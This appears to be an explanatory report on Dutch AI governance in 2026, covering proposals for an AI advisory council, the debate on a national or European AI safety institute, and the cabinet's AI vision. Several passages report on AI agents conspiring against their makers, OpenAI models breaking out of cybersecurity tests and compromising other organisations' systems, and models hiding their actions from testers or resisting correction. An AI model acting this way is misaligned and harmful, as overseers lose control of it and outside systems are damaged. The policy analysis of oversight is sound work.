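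The petition was much more detailed than the motion. The council would have a statutory mandate to advise on legislation and policy, which would make it harder for a minister to abolish it after unwelcome advice. It would also convene the councils of other EU countries. Its members would come from education, academia and civil society. It would work with industry, but companies could not have seats, because they might influence advice on rules that applied to them.

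The petitioners proposed three priorities for 2026: helping companies to innovate within the rules, keeping the Netherlands digitally autonomous, and studying AI's effects on the courts, healthcare and education. Loss of control was not one of them, though the council could have examined it under its general task of advising on risks. The petitioners were mainly concerned with AI that Dutch organisations were already using or about to use.

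Jetten's cabinet took office a month later without a council in place, and Dassen included one in his note that June.

### How an institute differs from a council and a regulator

A council gives advice based on what others have found. A safety institute runs its own experiments on AI models, for example to see whether a model can hack a network or hides what it is doing from testers. A regulator checks whether companies and public bodies obey the law, and can act against those that do not.

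| | Advisory council | Safety institute | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Not necessary; it can use published research | Essential, preferably before release and with some safeguards switched off | As far as the law allows |
| Staff | Experts from different fields and a small secretariat | Engineers and specialists in fields such as hacking and biology | Inspectors, lawyers and technical staff |
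| Main costs | Meetings and reports | Salaries that can compete with those of AI companies, and computing power | Inspections and legal proceedings |
| Ties abroad | Other national councils | Joint tests and shared methods with other institutes | Other supervisors and the European Commission |
| Can it stop a product? | No | Usually not | Yes, under certain conditions |

*Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the cabinet is considering Britain's AI Security Institute as a model. The British institute grew out of a taskforce for which the government set aside £100 million in 2023. It is part of a ministry and tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers, so it can warn the government about a model but cannot block its release. Britain is well placed to make such agreements because it is a large market and home to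 Google DeepMind. A Dutch institute would have less to offer developers.

The Netherlands chose a different structure for enforcing the AI Act. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet stap met toezicht op Europese AI-regels* (2026) sets out a bill that was open to public consultation until 1 June. Existing supervisors would check AI in their own sectors, and the AP, with a special board member for AI, would cover areas without a clear supervisor. The AP and the national inspectorate for digital infrastructure would coordinate the work.

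Dutch AI supervisors would check, for example, whether a recruitment system meets the requirements for high-risk AI. The European AI Office is mainly responsible for the most powerful general-purpose models, so a Dutch supervisor has little reason to hire people who can test them. An AI safety institute would therefore not simply duplicate the supervisors' work.

### The September 2026 budget debate

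Jetten said on 17 September 2026 that he wanted the Netherlands to have an AI safety institute too. According to *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026), an ANP news agency report on Nieuws.nl, he preferred to set it up with countries such as France, Britain and Germany, which he said already had one. He was responding to a proposal by Dassen, whose June note contained seventeen proposals, none of them for an institute.

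Dassen spent part of the debate interrupting other speakers to win support for stricter rules. Members mostly joked about Jetten's use of AI to write social media posts, Nieuws.nl reported. Dassen objected that they were treating a transformative technology as a laughing matter. CDA leader Henri Bontenbal denied that he was laughing about AI, but wondered whether the annual budget debate was the right occasion to discuss new rules. He offered to support a separate debate on AI if Dassen asked for one. He also backed the institute, possibly as a joint effort with countries such as Germany and France.

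The prime minister and the leader of a second coalition party supported the idea. Dassen's previous proposals for international action had not won such support. But their support committed them to little. According to ANP, nobody mentioned a budget, a date or the risks the institute would test for. Under the international strategy, officials were also already supposed to be considering what Dassen asked for.

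Jetten also wanted to discuss much tighter AI rules with like-minded countries at the UN General Assembly the following week. China and the United States would not take part in these discussions. The plan resembled Dassen's coalition of middle-sized countries, although Jetten spoke only of talks.

Events outside parliament probably helped. *NRC* had just published articles on AI agents that conspired against their makers and on AI executives' calls to slow development. On 25 September, Senator Nicolaï (2026) cited these articles in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, his questions to five cabinet members. He also referred to incidents in which OpenAI models had broken out of internal cybersecurity tests and compromised other organisations' systems.

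Nicolaï, of the Party for the Animals, asked whether Dutch security law covered a danger that came from a system's own behaviour rather than from a hostile state or criminal. He also asked which Dutch and European bodies could detect, investigate and, if necessary, immediately stop such a system, and on what legal basis. Six Dijkstra had asked a similar question in 2024, but Nicolaï could point to an actual incident and asked for the name of the responsible authority. A safety institute could help detect and investigate such a danger, but it would need separate legal powers, or a regulator's help, to stop it.

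### The AI vision of 6 November 2026

The cabinet published Rijksoverheid's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026) seven weeks after Jetten's statement. State secretary Aerdts coordinates the plan, which has three pillars:

1. Responsible development and use of AI. Dutch AI companies should find it easier to grow, and businesses and public bodies should adopt AI faster.
2. Access to advanced AI technology, and security. The Netherlands should be able to use the best models without depending too heavily on a few foreign companies, and should protect itself better against new risks.
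3. Steering the AI transition in line with public values. The AI Act sets the limits, and people should have more control over how AI affects their lives.

The institute comes under the second pillar. In its summary of the vision, the Rijksoverheid says the cabinet is examining the "possible" creation of a Dutch AI safety institute, which could help recognise and tackle new risks in time. The wording is hardly firmer than in July, although the prime minister had since come out in favour of the institute. The summary does not mention the AI council that the House had requested a year earlier.

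The only funding in the vision is €120 million for Dutch participation in a European AI project, which the cabinet had already set aside in September. Gore-Langton reported that Dassen told the broadcaster NOS the vision was a "toothless tiger", because AI could not be a top priority without a budget. This criticism is fair with regard to the institute. The cabinet could hardly give the institute a budget before deciding whether to found it, but it also reserved no money in case it did.

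The cabinet opens its letter by saying that the rapid and "disruptive" development of AI could profoundly change society, the economy, work, government and national security. The summary lists the security risks as more sophisticated cyberattacks, disinformation, foreign influence and dependence on a small number of companies, but does not include extinction or loss of control among them. IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026) also gives cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of what the institute would look for.

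The Dutch word *veiligheid* means both safety and security, which makes it harder to tell what kind of institute the cabinet has in mind. A security institute would concentrate on hackers and hostile states, while a safety institute would also test whether a model resists correction when nobody is misusing it. The British AI Safety Institute studies both, although the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. If the Netherlands adopts the new name and the cabinet's list of risks, its institute could end up narrower than the British one.

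The cabinet's other security plans also address misuse. They include Prometheus, an initiative for AI-driven cybersecurity, and an action programme for digital resilience. In early 2027, the cabinet will say more about computing power, including a plan for an AI factory in Groningen. In 2027 and 2028, the public will be able to discuss the opportunities and limits of AI. These plans could all go ahead without anyone examining whether people can keep control of advanced systems.

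An advisory report on the institute is due in December 2026. IO+ still described the institute as under investigation on 8 November.

### A Dutch institute, a European one or neither

The Dutch government has already had to judge the risk of losing control of AI, with little technical evidence of its own. According to Nicolaï, the security services concluded in December 2024 that autonomous AI gaining control over people was not "for now" a threat to national security. They called the chance that it would affect national security very small, and expected malicious users of AI to matter more in the following years. Nicolaï asked whether the incidents of 2026 had changed this assessment. The security services would need tests of the models themselves to answer him well. A Dutch AI safety institute would let the government choose which tests to run, even when its priorities differed from those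 of AI companies or other countries.

The Cyber Security Council, an independent body that advises the cabinet, similarly warns that Dutch cyber defences are too weak because the country lacks knowledge of AI, according to *AI als wapen bedreigt digitale veiligheid* from the computer users' association HCC. States and criminals share little or nothing about their methods, so the council wants the Netherlands and Europe to develop this knowledge themselves. It proposed a competition between teams of researchers and companies, possibly with experts from Germany and France. This supports investment in expertise, but through a competition rather than a permanent testing institute.

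A Dutch institute would also help the Netherlands work with other countries. In the vision, the cabinet names Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as "middle powers" it wants to work with. All four already have a safety institute, so a Dutch one would have obvious partners for joint tests. It would give the Netherlands something to contribute to the international network the cabinet wants to join.

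The main problem is access, since an institute is useful only if it can test the right models. American companies might see little reason to give another small institute early access, especially if they already work with the British one. The Netherlands could test models after release, but by then millions of people may be using them. It would also have to compete with higher-paying AI companies for a small number of specialists.

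A shared institute would avoid part of this problem. Several countries together could offer higher salaries, buy more computing power and put more pressure on developers. In its announcement of the international strategy, the Dutch government (2026) argued that no country can address the shared risks of AI alone, which is a better argument for a joint institute than for a national one.

Europe already has a body with stronger legal powers than the British institute. The Commission set up its AI Office on 21 February 2024, according to the Rijksoverheid (2024), and the office can require developers of general-purpose models to provide information and access. The Rijksoverheid also told the House that the office would work closely with the member states. Dutch researchers could join its work, or the Netherlands could pay for extra testing capacity there. The government would then depend less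 on companies' goodwill, but would have to persuade the office to run the tests it wanted.

Jetten's proposal includes Britain, which is outside the EU, so it does not fit entirely within the AI Office. A separate institute with France, Germany and Britain could use British expertise, but would not automatically have the AI Office's powers. The partners might also disagree about what to publish. France and Germany, which opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, might be reluctant to publicise the failings of a European model. An agreement that let the institute publish results without each government's approval would reduce this risk.

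One argument against creating either body is that enough organisations already work on the problem, and Adriaansens made a similar argument against the coordination centre. The AI Office supervises the most powerful models, the British institute publishes some of its findings, and the Dutch security services can ask their foreign counterparts for more. The Netherlands could instead spend the money on cyber defence, which would help regardless of which model an attacker used. An institute could also create false confidence in the models that passed its tests.

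This is a reasonable argument against a large Dutch institute, but a weaker one against a small team that runs some of its own tests and takes part in European ones. A government needs people who understand test results to be able to use them. Adriaansens promised in 2023 to watch whether the existing structures worked, yet in 2026 a senator still had to ask which authority could stop an AI system acting on its own.
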